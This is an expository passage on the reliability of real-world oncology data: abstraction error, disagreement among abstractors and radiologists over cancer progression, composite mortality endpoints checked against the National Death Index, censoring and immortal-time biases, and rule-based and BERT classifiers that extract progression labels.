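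During abstraction, more than 150 rules in the database immediately flag missing or impossible values, such as a date of death before the date of birth. Once all the charts for a type of cancer are complete, statisticians run more than 75 further queries to find entries that are inconsistent with each other. They do this in at least three rounds, and each time the centres either correct the flagged entries or record why they should stand.

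| Lavery and colleagues | Lung | Colorectal | Breast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,876 | 1,501 | 1,130 |
| Patients with at least one query | 34% | 29% | 53% |
| Queries in the first round | 1,074 | 699 | 846 |
| Queries in the second round | 404 | 187 | 350 |
| Queries in the third round | 65 | 22 | 154 |
| Queries that led to no correction | 30% | 50% | 49% |

The counts are a poor measure of accuracy because they fell partly as the centres corrected their data and partly as the statisticians rewrote queries that kept flagging correct entries. Automatic checks also miss plausible errors. If an abstractor marks a scan report as "stable" when the radiologist described growth, only comparing the entry with the report will reveal the error.

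Managers therefore compare a random 20% of records with the source documents. They class an error as major if it would affect a key outcome, for instance a missed progression on a scan report. Major errors appeared on fewer than 1% of genetic-test forms but on up to 8% of the imaging and oncologist-note forms, which record progression. The managers corrected the errors they found and rechecked error-prone fields in some of the other records. Lavery and colleagues don't report how many errors remained.

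An error rate per form can also mean a much higher rate per patient. *Artificial intelligence-aided clinical annotation of a large multi-cancer genomic dataset* used PRISSMM at one of the four centres, and the patients whose labelled scan reports it included had an average of 11 such reports each. If major errors occurred at random in 8% of reports, 60% of these patients would have at least one. Many errors would leave the date of first progression unchanged, and errors probably cluster in difficult charts, so the share of patients with a wrong date is likely to be well below 60%, though it could still be well above 8%.

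The last check is double abstraction, in which two people independently abstract the same chart. GENIE does this for 5% of patients, or about 94 of those with lung cancer. Lavery and colleagues found a kappa of at least 0.6 for the categories they tested, which came from the diagnosis, drug treatment and genetic test forms. They do not list the imaging and oncologist forms among those they tested, so the published kappa figures are not evidence that abstractors agree on progression. Survival estimates from the two sets of abstractions were similar, but this can happen even when abstractors disagree about individual patients.

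### How abstractors go wrong

Zozus and colleagues searched 155 articles for factors that affect the accuracy of abstraction, found 292, and asked experienced abstractors for their own lists. Researchers can often change factors in the instructions, the working conditions and the people, but can do little about those in the medical record itself. The abstractors mentioned limited time, interruptions and incomplete review of the record.

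Some documents and questions are more ambiguous than others. In *Automated medical chart review for breast cancer outcomes research*, kappa between human annotators was 0.90 for pathology reports and only 0.50 for surgeons' operative reports. From the operative reports, annotators identified which breast the surgeon had operated on with 99% accuracy, but the type of immediate reconstruction with only 60%. Whether a cancer has progressed can be just as unclear. An abstractor who reads "slightly larger, repeat scan in six weeks" has to decide whether the oncologist considered the cancer stable or worse.

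The same information may also appear in several places and conflict, a problem that the abstractors in Zozus and colleagues' study raised. Copying text from earlier notes makes this problem worse. A doctor who starts a new note from the previous one may carry the sentence "CT shows stable disease" from June into October, after the cancer has grown. An abstractor who relies on the October note could then miss the progression. A copied statement of progression could also lead an abstractor to date the progression too late.

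Some facts are never recorded in the chart. Ruth's first clinic, for example, had no record of her death. Patients at the GENIE centres also received care elsewhere, and the centres' records of what happened there may be less complete.

Even a complete chart can support several progression dates. Among the lung cancer patients in *Correlation Between Surrogate End Points and Overall Survival*, median PFS was 5.6 months when the researchers used the first report of worsening in either a scan report or an oncologist's note. It was 6.5 months when they used scan reports alone, 8.4 months when they used oncologists' notes alone, and 9.6 months when they required both to report worsening. They applied each rule consistently. If the instructions don't specify which rule to use, two abstractors can record dates months apart without either misreading the chart.

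Abstractors can also become less consistent with one another as they develop their own habits for difficult cases. Regular checks may limit this. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates*, studied a project on newborns with opioid withdrawal at 30 US sites. A second abstractor at each site repeated some of the first charts and then about one in every 25. A site with too many errors had to repeat the check on three more charts, and retrain if it failed again. The error rate fell by about half a percentage point with each further check. But the study had no comparison group, and only sites with many patients reached the later checks, so part of the fall may reflect which sites remained.

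### Disagreements and shared errors

When the two abstractors in double abstraction disagree, someone has to choose between their answers, which is called adjudication. In Garza and colleagues' study, a program compared the two versions of 215 charts and found 2,394 discrepancies. The abstractors and the coordinating team then reviewed the records together and concluded that the first abstractor had been wrong in 573 cases. These errors made up about 3% of the fields that contained an entry, but only about 1% of all fields, because many were empty.

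An oncologist often settles disagreements over how to label a cancer outcome. In *Inferring cancer disease response from radiology reports using large language models*, research staff and an oncologist separately classified each report, and a second oncologist made the final decision when they disagreed.

Adjudicating only the disagreements doesn't correct mistakes that both abstractors made, so data with higher agreement can contain more errors. Suppose 100 patients have progressed and each of two abstractors misses ten of them. If the errors are independent, both abstractors will miss only about one patient, and they will disagree on 18. Their agreement is 82%, and a perfect adjudicator will leave one error in the data. Now suppose that eight of the patients progressed at another hospital, so both abstractors miss those eight, and each also misses two different patients. Their agreement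 rises to 96%, but eight errors remain after adjudication.

Two abstractors can make the same error because they work from the same incomplete chart, follow the same faulty instructions or believe the same mistaken note. More double abstraction won't expose these errors. Finding them requires outside information, such as records from other hospitals or a fresh reading of the scans, and a check of some cases on which the abstractors agreed as well as those they disputed.

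### Whether and when

Abstractors may agree that a cancer progressed but disagree on the date, so a single agreement figure for progression can leave out much of their disagreement. Suppose two abstractors read 100 charts. Both find a progression in 50, neither finds one in 40, and only one of them finds one in the other ten. Their agreement on occurrence is 90%. In 35 of the 50 charts where both found a progression, their dates are within 30 days of each other, so their agreement on dates is 70%, which excludes the ten charts where they disagreed on occurrence. They agree on both whether and when the cancer progressed in 75 of the 100 charts, counting the 40 where neither found a progression and the 35 where their dates were close.

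Researchers need to measure agreement on both whether a cancer progressed and when, because the two kinds of error have different effects. A wrong date moves a drop in the progression-free survival (PFS) curve to the left or right. A missed progression removes the drop and leaves the patient counted as progression-free. Flatiron's abstractors agreed more often on whether a cancer had progressed than on when, though agreement on timing depends on how far apart two dates can be and still count as a match. A 30-day window allows a proportionally larger error for a patient whose cancer grows within two months than for one who survives for years.

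### Abstractors against an oncologist

Tempus, a US company that sells data from cancer records, tested its own abstractors on 222 people with advanced lung cancer. Two abstractors who didn't know they were in a study read each chart, and an oncologist reviewed 40 of the charts. In *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Utility of Clinical Abstraction Methods*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2025) report agreement between abstractors of 0.83 to 0.93 for the presence and date of progression, and 0.96 to 1 for death. They measured agreement with Gwet's coefficient, an alternative to kappa that stays high when most patients have the same answer.

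The progression figures cover only 181 of the patients. Mo and colleagues left out the 41 for whom the abstractors disagreed on the type of first treatment or gave starting dates more than 30 days apart. This makes some sense, because progression after a first treatment is hard to compare if the abstractors chose different treatments. But the excluded charts were probably among the more confusing ones, and the data that researchers buy will include charts like them.

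The oncologist matched at least one abstractor for 85% to 100% of patients on questions with fixed categories, and for 80% to 100% on dates, allowing a difference of up to 30 days. Counting a match with either abstractor gives higher agreement than comparing the oncologist with one abstractor. If the two abstractors disagree on 10% of patients and one of them matches the oncologist each time, a reported 85% corresponds to an average of 80% for a single abstractor. With only 40 patients, the 95% confidence interval for 85% is about 71% to 93%.

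Mo and colleagues also report that every patient with a dated progression had a start date for a second treatment. They offer this as support for the labels, and it suggests that few of the recorded progressions were false. But Tempus's abstractors may have missed progression in patients who received no further treatment, which would lower the labels' sensitivity. Some people with advanced lung cancer become too ill for another drug, and many patients in Flatiron's much larger lung cancer group had no recorded change of treatment after progression.

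### Radiologists reading the same scans

An oncologist who checks a chart still depends on what other doctors wrote. Trials assess the tumour more directly through blinded independent central review, in which the scans go to independent radiologists who don't know which treatment the patient received. Two of them read each patient's scans under RECIST, and a third settles disagreements. Researchers often treat this review as the best available reference standard for progression.

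Two radiologists reading the same patient's scans often disagree about whether or when the cancer progressed. In *What are RECIST 1.1 progressions made of?*, Beaumont, Cantini and colleagues (2026) examined five lung cancer trials with 1,718 patients. Two of 17 radiologists, all with at least ten years' experience, read each patient's scans. Both gave the same date of progression for 297 patients, and both found no progression in 746. For the other 675 (39%), they gave different dates or only one of them found a progression. Several members of the team work for Median Technologies, whose software the radiologists used, and the team thinks computer-aided detection could help reduce such disagreements.

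About half of the disagreements were only about timing, so the radiologists agreed on whether the cancer had progressed in roughly 80% of patients. They agreed on both whether and when it had progressed in only 61%. In four out of five of the timing disagreements, the second radiologist found progression one visit later than the first did. Visits were at least six weeks apart, so even a one-visit difference would count as a disagreement under a 30-day window.

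Abstractors often agree with each other more than these radiologists did. Their task is easier because they look for a judgement that a doctor has already written down, whereas the radiologists have to make one from the images. High agreement between abstractors is therefore weak evidence that doctors judge the tumours consistently.

New lesions caused 41% of the disputes, and measured growth caused 33%. The adjudicators accepted 88% of disputed new lesions in lymph nodes but only 41% of those in the lungs, where inflammation can resemble a tumour. Overall, they upheld 62.5% of the disputed progressions. Beaumont and colleagues treated these decisions as correct but acknowledged that the truth may be unknown. The adjudicator also had to choose one of the two readings, even if both were wrong.

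Radiologists sometimes disagree before treatment begins about which tumours to measure. Iannessi and Beaumont (2023), in *Breaking down the RECIST 1.1 double read variability in lung trials*, looked at the first scans of 1,720 patients in five trials. In 43.5% of patients, the two radiologists chose at least one target lesion in a different organ. The average difference between their sums of diameters ranged from 27% to 41%, depending on the trial.

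Ruth's scans show how this can change the result. Her sum of diameters rose by 17%, too little to count as progression. Suppose her target lesions were a tumour that grew from 34 mm to 44 mm and another that stayed at 24 mm. A radiologist who considered the second tumour too poorly defined to measure would have only the first as a target. It grew by 29%, so this radiologist would conclude that her cancer had progressed.

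Reviewers can also disagree more about progression than their overall agreement suggests. In the lymphoma study by Swain and colleagues, the two central radiologists usually agreed (kappa 0.66), mostly on complete responses. At least one of them found progression in only eight patients, and both found it in three of those eight.

### Local doctors and central reviewers

Trials also compare central reviewers with the local investigators who treat the patients. The local investigators usually report more responses. *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates* (Dello Russo and Navarra, 2022) covers 18 phase 3 trials, in which the local response rate was higher in 31 of 36 comparisons, by an average of 4.6 percentage points. The paper's own analysis of phase 2 trials found the same tendency. Most of those trials had no comparison group and did not hide the treatment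 from the doctors. A doctor who hopes that a new drug works may judge a borderline tumour to be smaller.

For PFS, the two kinds of review usually lead to the same conclusion about a drug. In a meta-analysis of 27 phase 3 trials, which several drug companies promoted, the ratio between the hazard ratios from local and central review was 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.08). Dello Russo and Navarra's earlier analysis of 28 phase 3 trials gave 0.98, also with no significant bias. But in a larger collection of 76 trials, ten had inconsistent PFS results, and in seven of those the local doctors found the greater benefit.

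These results are compatible with frequent disagreement about individual patients. If local doctors are equally late or equally optimistic in both arms of a trial, their errors largely cancel out in the hazard ratio, but the errors remain when a researcher reports the response rate or median PFS of a single group, or compares trial patients under central review with an external control arm from routine records. In routine care, the oncologist also knows which drug the patient is taking, and the abstractor copies the oncologist's judgement.

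### The accuracy a machine can be shown to have

Human disagreement limits what any test against human labels can establish. If two abstractors disagree on a yes-or-no question for 10% of patients, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 5%, and higher if they are sometimes both wrong about the same patient. A perfect program tested against each of them would agree with them at most 95% of the time on average, and their errors would look like the program's mistakes.

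The limit on measured agreement is lower for progression dates from scans. Beaumont and colleagues' radiologists disagreed on 39% of patients when the comparison included the date, so at least one of them was wrong each time. Even a program that always found the correct date would match a single radiologist in no more than about 80% of patients on average. Adjudication can raise this limit by removing some errors from the reference standard, but errors the radiologists share remain.

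A program's score can also overstate its accuracy. A program trained on abstractors' labels may repeat their errors, and a test against more of their labels will count those errors as correct. If an abstractor was right 90% of the time, a program that reproduced every one of their labels would score 100%. Leaving out difficult cases also raises scores. *Inferring cancer disease response from radiology reports using large language models* excluded reports that were indeterminate or that the annotators could not classify with certainty. Such reports are common in routine care, and a program that processes whole charts will have to handle them.

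Researchers need to read the cases where a program and a person disagree. *Artificial intelligence-aided clinical annotation of a large multi-cancer genomic dataset* describes a model for detecting signs of cancer in oncologists' notes that seemed to do badly on pancreatic cancer. Its score, the chance that it ranked a random note labelled as showing cancer above a random note labelled as free of it, was 0.78. The researchers found 45 apparent false alarms among 467 notes, and 28 of them concerned one patient. The patient's pancreatic cancer was in remission, but most of those 28 notes were written during treatment for metastatic breast cancer. The annotators had correctly recorded no pancreatic cancer, and the model had correctly detected cancer. Without that patient, the score would have been 0.93.

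## Establishing death dates and follow-up

Abstractors seldom disagree about a death recorded in a patient's chart, but many deaths are missing from charts because nobody told the clinic. Researchers therefore search other sources for deaths. When they find none for a patient, they have to decide how long to count that patient as alive.

### Why clinics miss deaths

Trial staff keep track of patients who enter a hospice, switch clinics or move away, but routine care includes no such follow-up. Clinics also usually have no medical or billing reason to record a death, according to *Development and Validation of a High‐Quality Composite Real‐World Mortality Endpoint* (Curtis, Griffith and colleagues, 2018). The only prompt may be a condolence letter. Practices also differ in how completely they record deaths. Among the 10,195 people with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer whom the study covered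 in Flatiron's network, the coded field for date of death held no more than 57% of the deaths at a quarter of the larger practices.

No single American source fills these gaps for every user. The National Death Index (NDI), a federal database of state death records, is the most complete, but each year's final file appears at least 12 months after the year ends. The index's rules also forbid commercial use, so data companies can check their work against it but can't sell its dates. The Social Security Administration publishes a death file too, but since 2011 the public version has left out deaths reported by states. It contained only 35% of the deaths among Curtis and colleagues' patients. Obituaries and burial records cover many more people, but they are scattered across newspapers and funeral homes. Insurance claims add deaths in hospital, because they record how each stay ended.

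### Combining the sources

A composite mortality variable merges several sources into one date of death per patient. Flatiron built its version with a program that matched patients to outside files by details such as name, date of birth and state of residence. If at least two sources gave the same date, Flatiron used it. If they all differed, it preferred the Social Security date, then the date from a commercial supplier, then the clinic's. It also discarded impossible dates, such as a death before the cancer diagnosis. When a patient had dates from more than one source, the dates were identical in over 92% of cases.

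Curtis and colleagues, who all worked for Flatiron or the drug company Genentech, compared the result with the NDI after adding each source:

| Sources combined | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exact date agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded field in the clinic's record | 66.0% | 97.1% | 88.7% |
| Plus commercial death data | 84.1% | 96.3% | 92.3% |
| Plus Social Security file | 88.8% | 96.1% | 93.8% |
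| Plus abstracted notes and letters | 90.6% | 96.0% | 93.5% |

Abstraction was the most laborious step and raised the share of deaths found by less than two percentage points. Flatiron used it only for patients who had no death date from another source and no recent visit. The commercial data helped much more. Combining all the sources also reduced the differences between practices, and the share of deaths found at the 25th-percentile practice rose from 57% to 85%. In melanoma, colorectal cancer and breast cancer, the combined sources found 85% to 88% of deaths.

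ConcertAI, another US company that sells cancer data, added insurance claims to its sources of death data. In *Validation of an all-source composite mortality endpoint in the US population*, Natanzon, Slipski and Walker tested the combined sources on 32,358 people across ten types of solid tumour. ConcertAI employed or paid all three. Clinic records, including abstracted notes, contained 75.5% of the deaths in the National Death Index. Adding government files and obituaries raised this to 89.8%, mostly because of the obituaries, and adding claims raised it to 95.0%. Specificity fell only from 98.2% to 96.5%.

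*Validation of a Composite Mortality End Point in a Large Clinicogenomic Real-World Database* (Kapilivsky, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the health record alone identified only 17% of deaths among 17,597 people with advanced cancer in Tempus's database. Adding outside death data and claims raised sensitivity to 82%, with a specificity of 95%. The date of death matched the NDI exactly in 86% of cases and to within 30 days in 96%. The starting sensitivities of 17%, 66% and 75.5% come from different patients and different kinds of record, but they suggest that a researcher can't assume a clinic's own death data are complete without checking them.

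Linking the sources can cause errors. *Beyond the EHR* (Scherrer, 2026), an interview with Tempus's head of outcomes research, describes how each organisation converts a patient's identifying details into a code, so that the same details always produce the same code. A changed surname or a misspelling could therefore cause a match to be missed. Flatiron's matching by name and birthdate can also fail, and a living patient with a common name can be linked to a stranger's death.

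For its German data, Flatiron Health combined clinic records with postal service information and compared the result with a cancer registry, according to its *Validation of composite mortality data in electronic health records-derived data in Germany* (2026).

### Errors in the reference standard

In Flatiron's lung cancer data, 136 patients had a date of death that the National Death Index lacked. The validation counts them as false positives, but many were probably dead. Curtis and colleagues reviewed the charts of 20 patients whose date came from the clinic's record. They confirmed one death and found that one patient was alive and the date was a typing error. Another eight patients had entered a hospice or stopped care, and the charts of the other ten were inconclusive. The team also reviewed 20 patients whose date came from the commercial supplier or the Social Security file. They confirmed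 11 of these deaths. Six other patients had entered or been referred to a hospice within a month of the supposed death, and the status of the remaining three was unknown.

The samples are small, but 12 of the 13 patients whose status the reviewers could confirm had died. The index may have lacked these deaths, or the team may have failed to match the patients to its records. The team couldn't classify the match for 3% of the cohort and counted those patients as alive.

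ConcertAI's results show the same problem. Specificity fell from 98.4% in early breast cancer to 59.6% in metastatic pancreatic cancer as the death rate rose, although specificity should not depend on how many patients have died. In the pancreatic group, the NDI recorded no death for about 104 of 1,069 patients, and ConcertAI recorded a death for roughly 40 of those. If all 40 deaths were real, the NDI had missed only about 4% of the deaths in the group, but this was enough to make the measured specificity very low because so few patients were still alive.

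Natanzon and colleagues argue that gaps in the index don't affect the measured sensitivity. This is true only if a company is as likely to find deaths missing from the index as deaths recorded in it. A patient with a misspelled name may be hard to match to any source, and if both the index and the company miss the death, the patient is counted as correctly labeled alive. The true sensitivity could then be lower than reported.

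### Which deaths go missing

*An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* (Carrigan, Whipple and colleagues, 2019) used the same 10,195 lung cancer patients to examine how much the deaths still missing from Flatiron's data affect survival analyses. Both Flatiron's data and the NDI recorded a death for 6,157 patients, only the NDI did for 639, only Flatiron did for the 136 unmatched patients, and neither did for 3,263. The sensitivity of Flatiron's data against the NDI is therefore 6,157/(6,157 + 639), or 90.6%.

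Carrigan and colleagues did not report sensitivity by race or region. The percentages below are unadjusted calculations from the counts in their paper.

| Group | Deaths found | Deaths missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,998 | 340 | 92% |
| Black or African American | 414 | 71 | 85% |
| Asian | 90 | 19 | 83% |
| Midwest | 1,198 | 66 | 95% |
| Northeast | 1,679 | 112 | 94% |
| South | 2,394 | 243 | 91% |
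| West | 868 | 192 | 82% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the larger gaps, since the 95% confidence interval is about 82% to 89% for Black patients and 91% to 93% for White patients. But race is missing for 18% of the people who died, and the counts are not broken down by race within each region, so the racial and regional gaps may overlap. Scherrer reports that Tempus's sensitivity also varied by race and region, and suggests that names are harder to match in some communities and that end-of-life customs differ between regions. ConcertAI's additional sources narrowed the gaps but did not close them. ConcertAI's sensitivity was 95.5% for White patients and 94.0% for Black patients, and it was again lowest in the West, at 90.1%.

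Curtis and colleagues mention that experts have suggested a threshold of 90% for good enough data. Flatiron's lung cancer data meet that threshold overall but not in the West. Unequal capture can also distort comparisons between groups. For example, if Black patients died at a rate 10% higher than White patients, but a database missed 15% of deaths in Black patients and 8% in White patients, the measured difference would shrink to about 2% if researchers censored each missed patient just before death. A model trained on such data could learn the same distortion.

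### How missing deaths lengthen survival

When a death is missing, researchers censor the patient, usually at the last recorded visit or treatment. This can bias survival estimates because the timing of that last contact is often related to how long the patient had left to live. Of the patients whose deaths Flatiron missed, 39% had died within a month of their last recorded activity and 74% within four months. Many had presumably stopped coming because they were dying.

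Statisticians call this informative censoring because dropping out is itself a sign of higher risk. Suppose a clinic is following ten patients at the start of a month. Two make their last visit on the first day and die two weeks later without the clinic learning of it. A third dies at the end of the month, and the clinic records the death. Because the first two are censored at their last visit, the Kaplan-Meier curve falls by one death among eight patients, or 12.5%, although three of the ten, or 30%, have died.

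Carrigan and colleagues measured the effect by calculating median survival with Flatiron's dates of death and again with the NDI's. The median was longer with Flatiron's dates, by 0.6 to 0.9 months according to the abstract but by 0.5 to 1.2 months across the six patient groups in the results. For patients who received platinum chemotherapy, the median was 9.5 months with Flatiron's dates and 9.0 with the NDI's.

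They then simulated poorer data by deleting a random 20% or 30% of the deaths Flatiron had found, which lowered sensitivity to 72.5% and 63.4% respectively. At 63.4% sensitivity, the median survival times were 3.3 to 9.7 months too long. The largest error was in patients with KRAS-mutated tumours, whose median rose from 23.7 to 33.4 months.

Real data with that sensitivity could overstate median survival by more than the simulations did. The simulations censored each patient with a deleted death at a random date between diagnosis and death, whereas the deaths that Flatiron actually missed tended to come soon after the patient's last recorded activity. If the risk of death is constant over time, missing 36.6% of deaths lengthens the estimated median by about 34% when censoring dates are spread evenly over each patient's survival, and by about 58% when every patient whose death is missed is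 censored just before dying.

Zhang, Gossai and colleagues (2021), in *Validation analysis of a composite real-world mortality endpoint*, extended Flatiron's test to 18 cancers and found that median survival estimates were 2.8% to 12.7% too long, depending on the cancer.

Hazard ratios were much more stable when both groups came from the same database. Carrigan and colleagues' comparisons between treatments and between tumour mutations changed little when they simulated missing deaths. But they deleted deaths at random, so each group lost a similar share. Their result does not show that hazard ratios stay stable when a database captures deaths more completely in one group than in another, as with patients in the West and the Midwest.

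An external control arm has unequal capture almost by design, because trials follow their patients closely and clinics don't. To imitate one, the researchers gave one group its dates from the NDI and the other group its dates from Flatiron. In one example, patients with a mutation in the gene EGFR played the part of the trial group, and patients without it were the controls:

| Deaths found among the controls | Hazard ratio for death |
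|---|---|
| All deaths in the NDI | 0.90 |
| 90.6% (Flatiron's data) | 0.97 |
| 72.5% (simulated) | 1.15 |
| 63.4% (simulated) | 1.26 |

With complete data, the trial group died at a slightly lower rate than the controls. In the worst simulation, its rate appeared 26% higher. Carrigan and colleagues, all but one of whom worked for Flatiron or Roche, describe the error at 90.6% as less than 0.05 and unlikely to change decisions, although in this example it was 0.07. They also call the error conservative because it makes a new drug look worse than it is. This reduces the risk of approving a useless drug but could lead a company to abandon a useful one.

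### Choosing the censoring date

The size of the error also depends on when researchers end the follow-up of a patient with no recorded death. One option is to end it at the data cut-off, the last day the dataset covers. If that were 31 December 2025, Ruth would count as alive for 33 months after her first infusion, although she died after 11. The other 22 months are what *Ghost-time bias from imperfect mortality ascertainment in aging cohorts* (2018) calls ghost time, the follow-up time a study counts after a death it has missed. Censoring Ruth at her last visit, on 12 December 2023, avoids ghost time.

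Censoring at the last visit can cause the opposite error, making survival look too short, when outside death files are good. Suppose 100 patients leave a clinic six months after starting treatment, and an obituary search finds all 40 who die in the following year. Those 40 stay in the calculation until they die, while the 60 survivors are censored at month 6. Estimated survival therefore falls to zero, even though 60 of the 100 patients are still alive at the end of that year. Censoring at the data cut-off date is better when death data are nearly complete, but the last visit is safer when many deaths are missing, although informative censoring remains.

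A very recent cut-off brings back ghost time even when the sources of death data are good, because some deaths take time to appear in them. Curtis and colleagues' commercial supplier had records of some deaths within seven days, but the team had not yet established how long researchers should wait before treating the data as complete.

The date of last activity depends on which records count as activity. Flatiron Health's *An evaluation of patient activity definitions and informative censoring* compared a rule that used only coded visits and treatments with one that also used dates from abstracted documents, in patients with small-cell lung, head and neck, and pancreatic cancer. The extra dates changed the censoring date for only a minority of the censored patients, but some of these dates were related to how long the patient was likely to live. For example, a patient whose record ends with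 a hospice referral has a much higher risk of dying soon than one whose record ends with a routine blood test.

Activity in a record does not prove that the patient was alive at the time. *Real-World Data Quality Framework for Oncology Time to Treatment Discontinuation Use Case* (2024) found that in one of two head and neck cancer datasets, 32% of patients with a date of death had clinical records dated after it, by a median of 11 days. Staff may have entered these records late. If the date of death were missing, such an entry would extend the patient's follow-up past death.

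Zabor, Pennell and Patil (2026), in *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies*, advise researchers to record why follow-up ended. Censoring is usually safe for a patient who was still attending when the study closed, but not for one who became too ill to attend. If a source gives only the month or year of death, they recommend recording only that and testing whether different assumed dates change the result. They warn that the last date a patient was known to be alive is not the same as the last date the patient was known to be free of progression.

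### What Tempus's 96% to 98% measures

Tempus reports an overall sensitivity of 82%, as well as sensitivities of 96% at six months, 97% at 12 months and 98% at 24 months. The time-point figures cover the same patients but use a different method, cumulative cases/dynamic controls, which compares patients who have died by each time point with patients still alive and under observation. Scherrer explains that this method includes only patients with enough follow-up. If Tempus has no recorded death for a patient and follow-up ends before the time point, the patient is censored and excluded from the calculation.

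Suppose the NDI has deaths within 12 months for 100 patients, and the Tempus data include 82 of those deaths. Of the other 18 patients, 15 were last seen before month 12, and three appear to be alive at month 12, perhaps because of a wrong date or a late entry. The ordinary sensitivity is 82/100, or 82%. The alternative measure excludes the 15 patients whose follow-up ended early, which gives 82/85, or 96%. By that measure, a dataset that included only 20 of the deaths and censored the other 80 patients before month 12 would score 100%.

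The higher figure measures how rarely Tempus's data show a patient as alive after the death date listed in the NDI. It suggests that the data contain little ghost time, but it does not measure the share of deaths that Tempus finds, which is still 82%.

Censoring these patients is better than counting them as alive, but it prevents inflated survival estimates only if patients who drop out have the same risk of death as those who stay. Scherrer argues that censoring is the correct method and ensures that survival is not inflated, but in the example, all 15 patients who dropped out died within the year. Comparing whole survival curves based on the composite and on the NDI is a better test because the result includes the effect of informative censoring. Natanzon and colleagues did this for ConcertAI and found a typical difference in median survival of 0.4 months in early cancers and 0.15 months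 in metastatic ones. The largest difference they report was in early non-small-cell lung cancer, where the median was 55.3 months with ConcertAI's dates and 53.0 with the NDI's. Without claims, it was 59.6.

### Patients who join after genomic testing

Even if a database records every death, survival estimates based on it will be wrong if it leaves out people who died early. Clinicogenomic databases such as GENIE include only patients who lived long enough to have a genetic test. If researchers count survival from the start of treatment, they include "immortal time" before the test, when nobody in the database could have died. This inflates survival estimates, and *Correlation Between Surrogate End Points and Overall Survival*, which used GENIE data, lists it among its limitations.

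Suppose 100 patients start treatment. Doctors test 50 of them at once and plan to test the other 50 at month 6. In each half, 20 patients die in the first six months and 15 in the next six, so 30 of the 100 are alive after a year. The database includes only tested patients: the first 50, and the 30 from the second half who lived to month 6. One-year survival among these 80 patients is 37.5% (30 of 80), while the true figure for all 100 is 30%.

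The standard correction, called delayed entry or left truncation, counts patients as under observation only from the date of their test. The first six months then include only the 50 patients tested immediately, of whom 60% survive. The next six months include 60 patients, of whom half survive. Multiplying 60% by 50% gives the correct one-year survival of 30%.

This correction works only if the timing of the test is unrelated to the patient's prognosis. Suppose that at month 6 doctors test only the 15 patients whose cancer is growing, and 12 of those die by the end of the year. The second period now has 45 patients and 27 deaths, so 40% survive it. The corrected estimate is 24%, which is too low, whereas the uncorrected estimate was too high.

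*Assessment of Temporal Selection Bias in Genomic Testing* (2020) measured the correlation between the timing of genomic tests and survival in 4,777 patients at one institution. Later testing was correlated with shorter survival (−0.18 on a version of Kendall's tau), meaning that the patient tested later had the shorter survival in about 59% of comparable pairs. The study found no such correlation in patients with stage IV cancer, perhaps because their doctors had reason to order a test whether or not the disease was getting worse. It did not estimate how many months the bias adds to or removes from measured survival, and the strength of the correlation probably varies between hospitals.

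Researchers have used several versions of the correction. *Estimating survival parameters under conditionally independent left truncation* applied one of them to people with metastatic prostate cancer in a database that Flatiron runs with the testing company Foundation Medicine. Patients entered on the date of their test report, and the method weighted them to account for differences in when they were tested. The weighting assumes that test timing is unrelated to survival among patients with the same recorded characteristics. The assumption fails if doctors order tests because patients are declining in ways the data do not record.

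A 2026 breast cancer study, *CBFB mutations predict endocrine therapy benefit in estrogen receptor–positive breast cancer*, used delayed entry, then repeated the analysis in only the patients who started treatment after the genetic test. These patients have no immortal time, but *Assessment of Temporal Selection Bias in Genomic Testing* warns that this restriction can select unusually high-risk patients. It recommends that researchers first measure the link between testing and survival in their own data.

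## Extracting labels with rules, classifiers and language models

The date a cancer progressed has to come from the patient's chart because no outside file lists it, whereas a death that a clinic missed may still appear in an obituary or a government file. Reading the 30,276 lung cancer charts in Flatiron's 2019 study at the median pace of 18 minutes each would take about 9,000 hours. Programs are much faster. Some apply rules to coded fields, some classify one document at a time, and some use a language model to search many documents and return an event, its date and the supporting text.

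### Rules for codes, drugs and visits

A rule-based algorithm looks for coded events that tend to follow progression. Researchers choose the events, such as a new cancer drug or a first code for metastasis, and set time limits to exclude changes that were part of the original treatment plan. A program then sorts each patient's entries by date and takes the first one that meets the rule.

*A Deep Learning–Enabled Workflow to Estimate Real-World Progression-Free Survival* (2025), a breast cancer study by the data company Nference, used a rule based on drug changes alongside its analysis of notes. All 316 patients were taking palbociclib and letrozole. If a patient started any of 20 other cancer drugs more than 60 days into that treatment, the program recorded progression on the day the new drug was started.

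Rules like this often flag false events. Lambert and colleagues cite earlier algorithms for insurance claims that caught more than 90% of recurrences and progressions, but about half or fewer of the events flagged were real. One reason was that the algorithms counted treatment changes caused by side effects.

Diagnosis codes have a different weakness because clinics enter them largely for billing. A code for liver metastases shows that a doctor saw a patient who had them, but not whether they had grown since the last visit. The date of the first code may also reflect when the clinic billed for the metastases rather than when they developed. Still, anyone can inspect the rules, and the same coded record always produces the same label.

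### Classifiers trained on labelled reports

A text classifier for progression learns from reports that abstractors have already marked as describing progression or not. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts them into numbers. During training, it adjusts its weights to make its output match the abstractors' labels as closely as possible. It then estimates the probability that each new report describes progression, and researchers choose the threshold above which they count a report as positive. They usually take the date of a patient's first positive report as the date of progression.

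*Empirical evaluation of language modeling to ascertain cancer outcomes* (Elmarakeby, Trukhanov and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models on 14,218 scan reports from 1,112 lung cancer patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. The simplest model counted words and gave more weight to those that were rare in other reports. The best was a version of BERT, a neural network that interprets each word in the context of the words around it. The researchers had trained this version further on 662,579 unlabelled reports from the same hospital.

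The main score was the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random report of progression above a random report without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The word counter scored 0.92 and the BERT model 0.95, and the paper calls such gains marginal. The gap was wider once the researchers set thresholds for flagging reports. The word counter found 66% of the reports of progression, with a positive predictive value of 72%, while the BERT model found 81%, with a positive predictive value of 75%. Even with an AUROC of 0.95, a quarter of the reports the BERT model flagged were false alarms.

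Performance improved quickly until the training data included about 300 patients, or 3,000 reports, and only slowly after that. Elmarakeby and colleagues suggest that a few key words may be enough to classify most cases, which would explain why simple models did so well. Lambert and colleagues found something similar when they replaced words in physicians' notes with nonsense and measured how the predicted probability changed. The most influential word was "progression", although its effect depended on the surrounding words and its position in the note.

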